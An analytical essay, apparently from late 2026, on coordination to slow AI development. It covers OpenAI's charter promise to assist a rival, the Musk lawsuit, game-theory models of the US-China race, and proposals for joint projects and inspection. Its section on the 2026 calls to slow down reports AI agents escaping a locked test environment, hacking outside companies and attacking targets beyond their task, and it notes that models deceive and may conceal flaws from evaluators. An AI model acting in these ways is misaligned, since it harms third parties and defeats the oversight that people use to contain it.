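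The charter, which OpenAI still had on its website in June 2026, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI writes that it is concerned the last stage of development could become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it gives as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

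The charter doesn't define "value-aligned". Presumably it means that the other project shares OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity. Almost every laboratory claims to share that mission, so someone has to judge whether the claim is sincere. OpenAI's founders had failed to judge one another's sincerity seven months before the charter.

"Safety-conscious" is easier to judge because it concerns what a laboratory does. It also gives a leader a small incentive to be careful, since OpenAI would then help it instead of competing with it. But the promise doesn't cover a reckless leader, so OpenAI remains free to race against one, and a race is most likely to end badly when the leader is reckless.

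The other project must also come close to AGI "before we do". If OpenAI is just as close, it can reasonably say that the condition is not met. So the clause applies when the other project is clearly ahead and needs help less, but not in a close race, where each side cuts corners to stay ahead.

OpenAI gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years only as an example of a trigger, so it could stop competing earlier or later. The trigger also requires a forecast, and experts may disagree widely about it. If two projects each have a 60% chance of reaching AGI within two years, it is unclear which should help the other. The forecast may also depend on whether OpenAI helps. A rival with a 45% chance alone and a 60% chance with OpenAI's staff and computers would qualify for help only if the forecast assumed that OpenAI would provide it.

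The period is also short. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of finishing within two years, and its chance of finishing in any given month, if it hasn't already, stays the same. If the two companies took six months to work out the terms of a case-by-case agreement, the chance that the rival would finish before they agreed is 1 − 0.5^(1/4), or about 16%.

The charter doesn't specify whether OpenAI would lend researchers, hand over computers or merge outright, so OpenAI and the rival would have to work that out. In a March 2019 draft announcement of its new for-profit arm, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got reduced payouts or none.

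OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions are met. To persuade it, a leader would have to reveal how close it was, and probably how its system worked and what precautions it took. If OpenAI then decided the project didn't qualify, it would continue racing with much better knowledge of its rival. The leader would therefore want to withhold this information until OpenAI stopped competing, but OpenAI would want it before agreeing to stop. A neutral inspector who reported only whether the conditions were met could help, but the charter does not provide for one.

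### Why keep it?

The promise is in OpenAI's interest only if it values a rival's success highly enough. Suppose that in a race the rival has a 60% chance of winning safely, OpenAI has a 20% chance, and there is a 20% chance of disaster. If OpenAI stops and helps, the rival's chance rises to 90% and the chance of disaster falls to 10%. Let OpenAI value its victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and the rival's victory at v. Racing has an expected value of 0.2 + 0.6v and helping has an expected value of 0.9v, so helping is better only if v is greater than two thirds.

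In 2018 OpenAI professed a value of v close to 1. It said in its charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI, which is close to Yudkowsky's principle that your success counts as my success. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed the later restructuring, quotes Brockman saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". This attitude was believable from a charity that had raised perhaps $130 million in donations.

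The promise to help a rival is much less natural for an investor, whose shares might be worthless after the company stopped competing. OpenAI anticipated this problem when it created its "capped-profit" company in 2019. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the company's duty to the charter first, even if they lost some or all of their stake, and the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. On paper, this was a sensible way to protect the promise from the people who would lose money if the company kept it.

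The board's power proved weaker in practice. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, but within days he was back and most of the directors had left. The dispute was not about the assistance clause, but a board that cannot remove its chief executive would have great trouble ordering the company to give up the race.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose as well as its shareholders' returns. Under the old operating agreement, the duty to the mission and the charter's principles came before any obligation to make a profit. The Fletcher School reported that after the change the company was worth more than $500 billion and the nonprofit foundation estimated its own endowment at about $130 billion. If most of that endowment is the foundation's stake in the company, other shareholders own roughly three quarters of it.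 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the state had secured concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose, and predicted that "safety will be prioritized".

A duty to safety could still give OpenAI's directors a reason to help a careful rival, but doing so would now cost thousands of times more than the charity had raised.

### Musk's lawsuit

A rival cannot easily sue OpenAI for breaking the promise, because the charter is a public statement of principles, not a contract. Musk, a founder who had given money, seemed to have a better chance. He sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by adding a for-profit arm. He asked the court to undo the reorganisation and remove Altman and Brockman. He also sought an order that would have forced OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, to give up as much as $180 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

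The defendants replied that Musk had known of the plans all along, according to PBS. His emails support them on several points. In 2015 he suggested that a standard company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better than Altman's structure, and in 2017 he negotiated over a for-profit company. When Altman sent him the draft announcement of the capped-profit company in 2019, he asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it.

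Musk's position is coherent, however. In 2017 he told the others they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and they chose the nonprofit. Two years later they created a for-profit arm anyway. In October 2022, after seeing a report that valued OpenAI at $20 billion, he texted Altman, "This is a bait and switch." Altman replied that it felt bad, but that OpenAI had seen no other way to raise the capital it needed. The two sides also disagree about how much Musk contributed. He told Altman he had provided almost all the early funding, while OpenAI's published figures put his share of donations at no more than a third.

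Both accounts fit the evidence fairly well. Musk could accept a charity or a company he controlled, but not a company Altman controlled. Altman and Brockman could accept a company as long as Musk didn't control it. Each side said its preference would protect humanity from a dictator, and each may have believed it.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, rejected Musk's claims after about two hours because he had missed the three-year filing deadline. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure (Fortune, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they also did not need to consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted wrongly by trying to hire its employees for a rival business. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said she had been prepared to dismiss the case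 "on the spot". Musk called the verdict a terrible precedent and said he would appeal.

The deadline for suing is a serious problem for any partner who relies on the courts to police a coalition like this. Control of OpenAI shifted in several steps over a decade, and a partner who waits to see where the steps lead may lose the right to object to the early ones. But a partner who sues at the first step has to break with the coalition while there is little evidence that anything has gone wrong.

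### The clause in 2026

On 26 April 2026, the day before the trial began, OpenAI published a new set of five principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) did not mention stopping for a rival, which Euronews (2026) pointed out at the time. Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

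The new wording is broader in that it does not require the other efforts to be value-aligned or ahead. But it contains no commitment to stop competing, and OpenAI would presumably take part in such a pause as an equal and resume afterwards. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, but did not explain what had happened to the 2018 commitment. In June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the ones that guide its work, but the charter stayed online with the old promise in it. OpenAI has therefore not withdrawn the promise, but it is unclear whether it still applies.

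OpenAI has not announced that any project meets the conditions. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, given why its founders left OpenAI. Anyone invoking the clause for Anthropic would have to show that it was clearly closer to AGI than OpenAI, and OpenAI could reply that it was just as close. A reader of the charter asked years ago how OpenAI would know that a project had a better-than-even chance of success, and the company has never published a method.

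Another of OpenAI's promises had a similar weakness. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to the technology, so a great deal of money depended on who declared that AGI had arrived. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracked the clause's wording over the years, found that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026. Microsoft and OpenAI seem to have negotiated its removal before anyone had to apply it.

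One can reasonably argue that OpenAI should drop its promise to assist a rival. Altman has written that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is for nobody to have the ring. OpenAI's founders set out to prevent a single winner, but the promise would put two leading laboratories' talent and computers behind one project. It makes the race safer if the main danger is an accident caused by rushing, but could make things worse if the main danger is someone gaining power over everyone else.

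Cooperation has since returned in other forms. OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026 and backed a general slowdown. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that in October Altman told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. One was for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to merge, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026). In another, the first company to build a self-improving AI would use the proceeds to destroy everyone else's AI chips.

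Altman was describing these ideas and may not have endorsed them. A merger would end the race between the three companies, but they would first have to agree on who would run the merged company. Amodei left OpenAI while Altman was running it, and Musk helped found OpenAI so that Google would not win.

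## States: the race between the United States and China, and plans for one international project

Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google merged, China would still have its own laboratories. Governments also have armies, spies and control over exports, so a race between states could end in war as well as an accident. Two recent works use game theory to analyze whether the United States and China could hold back together, and their conclusions seem to be opposite.

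### A race that threatens the racers

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) addressed people who want the United States to build superintelligence before China does. They accepted for the sake of argument that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. They argued that, on those assumptions, a race would endanger even the state that was winning.

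The race could start a war. A machine that gave a decisive advantage would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, and a nuclear power that saw this coming might attack the leader's data centres and chip factories first. The leader can avoid this danger only if its rival doesn't understand the stakes, doesn't know how far the project has got, or still expects to win. But a rival that doesn't understand the stakes isn't racing, a project of this size is very hard to hide, and a rival that still expects to win must be close behind, so the leader has no time to work on safety. The leader would also lose its lead if spies stole its work, but security that stopped them would give the rival more reason to attack.

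The winner might also lose control of its machine. One state is likely to gain a decisive advantage only if AI improves extremely fast, because otherwise other states could keep up. That speed would leave little time to work out how to control a machine more powerful than any army. Even if the control methods worked, the few people in charge would also have power over their own country, and Katzke and Futerman warned that an American project could destroy the democracy it was meant to defend.

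They therefore modelled the race as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. Holding back is better when q is above one ninth, so a state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back too.

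These payoffs are illustrative, and the conclusion depends mostly on the payoff of 2 for a state that races alone. A government that expected to win without a war or an accident might put that payoff above 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Even if the danger to democracy deters a country, it may not deter the country's leaders, because a president or party chief who expected to command the machine might see the extra power as a gain.

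### RAND's model

In a model by Abraham and colleagues, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The winner gets A and the other gets B, which is smaller but still positive because the technology spreads. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount c, whose size the model leaves open, because the risk of catastrophe rises. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance of winning falls from one half to x.

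A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore increases its expected prize by g = (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also imposes the cost c on both countries. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if g is greater than c and a stag-hunt coordination game if g is smaller. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries bear c anyway, so accelerating too is always better.

For example, suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, so that g is 0.25 × 80 = 20. A country's expected payoffs at two levels of danger are:

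| | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, the rival is cautious | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| It is cautious, the rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |

When c is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. When c is 30, each country does best by matching the other. Relative to accelerating, caution then gains a country c − g if its rival is cautious and loses it g if the rival accelerates. Caution is therefore the better choice when q(c − g) > (1 − q)g, or q > g/c. A country would need to be 67% confident that its rival will be cautious, compared with 11% under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs.

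Abraham and colleagues also modelled a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance h that AGI arrives in each. Until then, each country earns an income every round: C if both are cautious, D if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. Suppose that they agree to be cautious, and that if one cheats, both accelerate from then on. In slightly rearranged form, their condition for the agreement to hold is

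c + (C − D)(1 − h)/h > hg + (1 − h)(F − D).

The left side is what a party loses by cheating and ending the agreement, and the right side is what it gains during the round when it cheats. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose g = 20, c = 10, and C, D and F are 3, 2 and 4. If h is 10%, the loss is 19 and the gain is 3.8, so both parties keep the agreement. At 50% the loss and the gain are both 11, and above that the agreement collapses. Restraint is therefore easier to maintain while AGI seems far away.

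The model probably overstates how well retaliation works, because a country that cheats has better odds for only one round. After that, both countries accelerate and their chances are equal again. In a real race, the cheating country would keep its head start, as the reckless developer does in Han and colleagues' short race.

Income can also undermine restraint when retaliation isn't possible. Suppose each country must choose one pace for the whole race, with c at 30 and h at 10%. Caution saves 10 more than it gives up when AGI arrives, but on average nine rounds of income come first. If accelerating alone earns over 1.1 more per round than mutual caution, a country will accelerate even though the final contest is a stag hunt. Profits from ordinary AI products could easily be that large compared with the stakes, unless governments take the final danger very seriously.

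### The beliefs that separate the two games

The RAND paper's title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma, but its model allows for both games. Its main disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is over how large the danger is compared with the gain from finishing first, and neither work measures the danger or the gain.

The two governments also have to agree on the answer. Suppose Washington puts the cost at 10 and Beijing puts it at 30, while g is 20 for both. Washington will accelerate whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, knowing this, will accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues assumed that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and listed differing perceptions as future work.

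The result also depends on how bad it is to lose. If the winner would dominate the loser, B might be −100 instead of 20. The gain from accelerating, g, would then rise from 20 to 50, and a shared cost of 30 would no longer be enough to prevent a prisoner's dilemma. A decisive military advantage therefore makes a race both more tempting and more dangerous, and Katzke and Futerman's conclusion holds only if the danger grows more than the temptation.

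The two works also describe different agreements. In RAND's model, one country still develops AGI when both are cautious, so if B is −100, each has a 50% chance of being dominated even when both keep the agreement. Under the treaty that Katzke and Futerman favour, neither country builds a superintelligence, so neither has to fear the other's victory. An agreement only to go more slowly may therefore not be enough for states that fear domination.

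RAND also assumes that one reckless country creates all the danger. If recklessness by a second country would add harm greater than g, that country should stay cautious even while its rival accelerates. Unilateral restraint would then be sensible, which it never is in either work's main model.

A treaty could also change the prizes, much as a windfall clause would. Suppose the winner had to hand over part of the benefits, so that A fell from 100 to 75 and B rose from 20 to 45. The gain from accelerating would fall from 20 to 7.5, and even a shared cost of 10 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

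### Bostrom's case for a joint project

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued for international collaboration partly for this reason. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 28*, he thought collaborators would hurry less, share more ideas about safety, and do less damage by fighting over the lead. He also thought slower progress would give everyone more time to respond, and that more people would share in the results.

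Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom thought compromise might be easier because extra wealth is worth little to someone already rich. But he warned that people might want much more wealth if it could buy, for instance, extra time to live instead of entertainment that nobody has time for.

He also thought it better to start collaborating early, while nobody knows who will benefit most. Suppose that two states compete for a prize worth 100 and that racing costs each of them 20. With equal chances, racing is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each, so both prefer an even split, which gives them 50 each. If they wait until one has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 60 to the leader and nothing to the other. Both would still gain from a deal that gave the leader between 60 and 100, but the leader would refuse an even split and have good reason to demand most of the prize.

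The drawback is that governments may not take the project seriously so early. Bostrom suggested starting by promoting the common good principle, which is easy to endorse. A reader of the guide thought a principle alone would not be enough, and that the partners' work must be so intertwined that nobody could win by cheating. This is a good argument for merging teams instead of only promising to share the results.

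A merged project would be hard to keep secure, because each added partner is another possible source of leaks. If each of ten national teams has an independent 5% chance of leaking the design, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Bostrom thought the project might need almost complete isolation from the outside world, a level of security that is nearly infeasible. Isolation would also make it harder for the members' own governments to see what the staff were doing.

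Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose replies appear in the same guide, pointed out that a highly secretive project makes less sense if progress in AI is long and gradual. He also thought that companies might invest in safety for selfish reasons, for example if customers rewarded them for it. If so, competition would do less harm than Bostrom feared.

A software developer who commented on the guide worried that an international project would be slow, over budget and full of errors, because the best software comes from small teams whose members know each other well. The developer proposed that one team in one place write the program while outside teams checked it for mistakes. A team that found one might win the right to take over. This would let the members check the work without ten governments having to write a program together.

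### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent is the plan that Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. It called for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that made material for bombs. The authority would also inspect and license other atomic work and do its own research. Once the system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

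Baruch based his plan on a report by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The report had suggested spreading the authority's plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have plants too. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it.

The Soviet Union objected to the order of the steps, because it would have had to admit inspectors and give up independent work on the bomb while the United States still had the only bombs. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then set up controls. Under his proposal, the United States would have had to disarm before it could check whether anyone else was building a bomb.

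The veto was also a serious obstacle. At the end of December 1946, the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could expect to lose other votes by similar margins, so it had good reason to keep its veto. Inspectors would also have learned the locations of Soviet mines and factories, which American bombers could then have attacked.

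Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb project in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained much of the American design, so he had little need for American knowledge. In July 1946, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The plan's failure supports Bostrom's view that rivals should agree before one of them is far ahead, because by 1946 the United States already had a lead to give up and the Soviet Union was catching up fast.

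### Four designs for an AI project

Some proposals take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as their model. About two dozen states, mostly European, pay for it roughly in proportion to their national incomes, but each has one vote on its council. CERN's founding treaty excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. A member can leave by giving notice. Spain did so in 1969 and rejoined in 1983.

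CERN's rules on open publication suit a science whose results do little harm. A laboratory that published the design of a powerful AI would help every country that wanted to race, and outsiders would benefit without paying. A similar laboratory for superintelligence would therefore have to keep some results secret, and its members would need to agree on who could see them.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a stricter arrangement in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. The consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban all other such work. It would be highly secure and would divide the benefits fairly among the signatories. Companies could still make AI for narrow purposes. The proposal set aside whether the ban was politically feasible and what rules would enforce it, the points on which the Baruch Plan failed.

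*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a 2025 report from Forethought, takes as its model the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. When Intelsat began in 1964, its members voted in proportion to their investment, and the United States held just over 60% of the shares. A permanent agreement that came into force in 1973 capped any member's voting power at 40%. The United States accepted less control over time, and its partners got access to a system few of them could have built alone.

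Intelsat required members who wanted separate international satellites to consult it about any significant economic harm to the shared system. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks could coexist peacefully, but that would do little to reassure states that expected only one superintelligence to prevail.

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes a model in which private companies would develop AGI under the laws of their host country, and investors and governments around the world could buy shares in them. This would require the fewest new institutions, because companies, stock markets and property law already exist. In RAND's terms, a rival country that owned part of the winning company would have a higher B.

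The designs would answer the main questions for a coalition in these ways:

| | CERN-like laboratory | MAGIC | Intelsat-style body | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States | Signatory states | Investing states | Anyone who buys shares |
| Votes | One per state | Joint control by members, with a formula still to agree | By investment, with a cap | By shares, under the host country's law |
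| Benefits | Published results | Fair division among signatories | Returns in proportion to investment | Dividends and share gains, plus taxes for the host |
| Outsiders | May use published results and compete | Signatories would ban rival projects | May buy the service and compete | May buy shares |
| Leaving | A member gives notice and loses its vote | Penalty still to agree | A member settles its account | An investor sells |

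Only MAGIC would directly stop a race, and only if every capable state joined. An Intelsat for the United States and its allies would exclude China, which might see it as a larger American team. Shares would also do little to protect a state that fears domination, because the host could freeze them, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

None of the three models based on existing institutions includes much of a penalty for leaving. A departure could do more damage to an AI project than to a particle physics laboratory, because the departing state might take the design with it. A project could adapt Acheson and Lilienthal's idea by storing the parts of its system in several countries so that no member could run it alone, but this protection would fail if anyone copied all the parts.

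### What inspectors can check

Katzke and Futerman argued that an agreement between states could survive with imperfect inspection. One of their examples shows why, although they used it to make a different point. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will build.

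Now suppose that inspectors would detect a secret Chinese project 70% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that China has one falls from 20% to (0.2 × 0.3)/(0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), or about 7%. Restraint is then the safer choice, and it would remain so as long as inspectors could detect a secret project more than about 56% of the time.

Inspectors have the most evidence to work with while a leading project needs huge numbers of chips. If each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Inspectors can see the buildings and power lines in satellite images, and customs records can help them trace the chips. Katzke and Futerman also propose using whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips.

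A secret project's staff can also reveal its existence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing fission research, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Inspectors could interview researchers and ask why well-known scientists had disappeared from public view. But they could not tell what a researcher had worked out privately, or stop the researcher from remembering it after leaving.

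Better algorithms would weaken these checks. If the computing needed for a given system halves every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 3,100 in five years. A state might also divide the work among many sites, each no larger than an ordinary office building. Katzke and Futerman acknowledged that either change could make control harder. Once a system exists, inspectors also cannot tell from counting chips how many copies of it people have made.

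Coe and Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states refuse inspections open enough to prove compliance because these would also expose military secrets. Inspection works best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and isolated from the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on this paper, thought that AI in general does not meet these conditions but that a superintelligence project would, since it would need the very largest data centres and would have no everyday uses until it succeeded.

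That is doubtful if companies approach superintelligence by steadily improving products they already sell. The same data centre could serve customers in the morning and train a dangerous system at night, so an inspector would have to look at the work itself to tell which it was doing. States could make inspection easier by keeping military computers in separate data centres, as Katzke and Futerman suggested.

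### Objections to one project

A single international project would bring its own dangers, even if it passed every inspection. Katzke and Futerman warn that a winner's leaders could escape democratic control, and this warning also applies to the managers of a world monopoly. Spreading the votes helps, but how much depends on the voting rules. Suppose that three members hold 40%, 30% and 30% of the votes and that decisions need two thirds. The largest member can block any decision and needs only one partner to pass one, so those two could use the machine against the third.

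One project might also try fewer ideas. If three independent teams each have a 40% chance of finding a reliable way to control a superintelligence, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, compared with 40% for a project that backed only one approach. A single project could still run several teams, as the Manhattan Project did when it pursued different ways of making bomb material at once. That would cost more, and the teams might start competing for control.

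States would also have reasons to stay outside. The more members slow down, the better an outsider's chance of winning, and a state that was the only one outside would have no competitors. To attract members, a project can offer benefits only to those who join, or its members can refuse to sell chips to anyone else. But a large country that can't buy chips has a strong incentive to learn to make them, so this pressure is likely to weaken over time.

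### Official talks in late 2026

The United States and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, a much less ambitious step than a joint project (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former officials told Chow that the talks could give the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China presumably knows this, so it has a reason to reveal little.

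On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The discussion left out American restrictions on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry called an exchange during that month's trade talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

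Later that week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while China calls it an AI dialogue. The American term could cause trouble in a treaty, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI technology generally, and Katzke and Futerman's case for inspection depends on being able to separate superintelligence from other AI.

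The two governments planned another round of talks for November, but by the 17th they had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also had not publicly explained who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what either side should do after one. Without such rules, one side could mistake an accident for an attack. Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before their release, but China's public summary did not mention such checks.

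An incident channel does not limit how fast either country develops AI, but it could help in RAND's model, where cooperation depends on both governments believing that the danger is large. If each side reports its accidents honestly, their estimates of the danger may converge. However, either side could hide an accident that exposed a weakness, or use the other's reports to learn how advanced its systems were.

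China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further in public in October, saying that the two countries should develop and govern AI together and discuss rules for the whole world (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026). He did not propose a joint laboratory or a limit on China's own work. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

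Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he thought competition over AI would not affect this agreement. The agreement addresses one way AI could cause a war, but each country remains free to build a system that could defeat the other. It would also be very hard to verify, since inspectors would need to see how each army gives its orders.

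Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said China had ordered few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own, and that it was probably many years behind. He also said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

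## The 2026 calls for laboratories to slow down together

By late November 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government had agreed to limit the speed of its AI development. People at the American laboratories had been asking since the summer for such a limit, or at least for the means to impose one.

On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company said that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

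### The letter and the September call

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch on 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. The signatories included Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

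They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", as quoted on Reece's blog (2026).

The letter was not binding and left the decision to slow down for later. A company could help build the tools on its own without falling behind in the race, which may explain why OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. The case for starting early is that the tools will take time to build. thezvi argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without early groundwork, companies and governments will be unable to coordinate when they need to, or will have to use much worse methods.

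On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down immediately. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

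He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study, which answers the common objection that nobody would know what to do with a pause.

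Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check its training as well as its finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. A company that lets in evaluators when its competitors don't puts itself at some disadvantage and may expose some secrets, but it can keep training at full speed. Slowing down alone would put it at a much greater disadvantage, and Anthropic did not promise to do that.

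Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed Amodei's call. They specified no speed or date, so it would be hard to tell whether any of them had broken his word.

### Washington, Paris and the November plan

The US government preferred voluntary arrangements. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that it had met the companies at the White House in August and settled on a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards among its terms.

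The accord is also voluntary, although the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). The accord's terms did not include slowing down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

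A company that keeps the Paris promises when others do not will reveal its failures to rivals, who can learn from its accidents while revealing nothing in return. This disadvantage is small compared with months of delay, but it gives a signatory some reason to interpret "serious" narrowly.

Later in the autumn, Amodei (2026) asked for binding rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The law would let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

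That wait applies at the point where AI development begins to accelerate. A laboratory whose model can do most of the work of building its successor has the strongest reason to use it immediately, before anyone has studied it for long. Amodei's proposal would let evaluators look for deception or sabotage first, but 60 days is little time to find a flaw that the model might conceal.

Anthropic has voluntarily taken some steps towards the framework and has begun to work with embedded evaluators. Amodei bases his hope for acting alone on what he calls the "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practices made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice.

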